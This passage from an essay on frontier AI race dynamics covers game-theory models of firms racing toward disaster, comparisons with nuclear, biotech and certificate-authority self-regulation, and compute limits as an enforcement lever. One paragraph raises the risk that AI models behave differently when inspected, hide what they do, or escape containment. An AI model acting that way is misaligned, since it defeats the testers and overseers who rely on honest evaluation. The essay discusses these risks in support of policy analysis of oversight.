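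A large enough disaster would hurt all frontier AI developers, and economists have begun to ask whether that is enough to restrain them. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm compares the percentage that further progress would add to its profits with the chance of disaster. In an invented example, another month of development adds 5 per cent to profits. If that month carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance is 10 per cent, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. The danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that stops alone loses ground and can still lose its profits in a disaster.

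In this model, each firm will stop at a definite point if it can see when the other stops. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, and disaster becomes certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

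In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and restart. They find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide progress until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Model 2 is a problem for this reason as well as for what it might do. Outside evaluators could therefore help, even without power to punish, by confirming that a competitor had slowed down, which would make it less risky to be the first to stop.

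In an illustrative calculation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months. A binding common rule on how much they put into research lengthens that period to 69 months. Each laboratory also races harder when there are more of them. The figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, but the direction of these effects supports starting with a small group.

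All three papers assume that firms fully expect a disaster at one of them to harm them all. AI accidents so far have been too mild to create that expectation. They have somewhat reduced trust in the company responsible and reduced trust in its competitors much less, so fear of the next accident does not yet restrain a developer the way INPO's members restrain each other.

### Less time to learn

Most of the stronger rules in the table came from repeated failures that their industries survived. Browser makers dealt with Comodo, DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust in turn, and learned something from each case about how to remove the next offender. Chrome began requiring certificates to appear in public logs about seven years after DigiNotar collapsed. Responsible Care took longer than that to add outside auditors.

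Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. At a rate of one flagship every three months, a developer would release 28 in the seven years that certificate rules took. A consortium that revised its tests once a year would usually be testing for the faults of models that had already been replaced.

AI developers have plenty of small failures to learn from. Experts blamed the summer's hacking incidents on preventable weaknesses in the test environments, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). A shared rule on how to isolate a model during tests could quickly fix many of these weaknesses, and developers have little to gain by resisting it.

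But there is a good argument that the historical comparisons mislead, because an AI model, unlike a reactor or a plasmid, might behave differently when inspected or try to escape containment. INPO and NIH could learn from small failures because the hazard stayed much the same from year to year. If models become better at hiding what they do, a long run of good results could come just before the worst failure, and there might be no second chance to correct the rules.

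AI developers also have much more to gain from cheating than biology laboratories did. A lead in AI can speed up research on the next model, so it may grow instead of fading after a month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Far less money depended on whether a laboratory in 1976 used P2 or P3 containment. Governments also want AI for their armies, so the state that would have to back a private rule may prefer that its favourite developer break it.

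This argument is convincing about future models that outwit their testers. It is less convincing about much of what went wrong in 2026. Companies ran dangerous tests on badly isolated systems and did not read their own records, and older industries know how to deal with that kind of carelessness.

### Chips are easier to count than risks

In one respect AI should be easier to control than DNA or forged packets, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of scarce hardware, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small team and a willing clinic. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days. That many chips are hard to hide because they need a very large electricity supply, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones.

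Scarcity also limits who can catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, still came within about three months of the public frontier. Some observers suspect that it trained its models on the answers of American ones, or got advanced Nvidia chips despite export controls. If it did train on those answers, hardware limits weaken as soon as a strong model is on sale, because a follower needs less computing power to imitate the model than the leader needed to build it. Hardware limits also do little to restrict the use of a finished model, which takes far less hardware to run than to train.

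Scarce hardware therefore makes some rules easier to enforce than others. An inspector can count chips and hours, so a limit on the speed or size of training is fairly easy to check, but a rule that a model must be safe still requires a working test for safety. The cloud providers would have to open their records, and Google would be reporting on itself when the models were its own.
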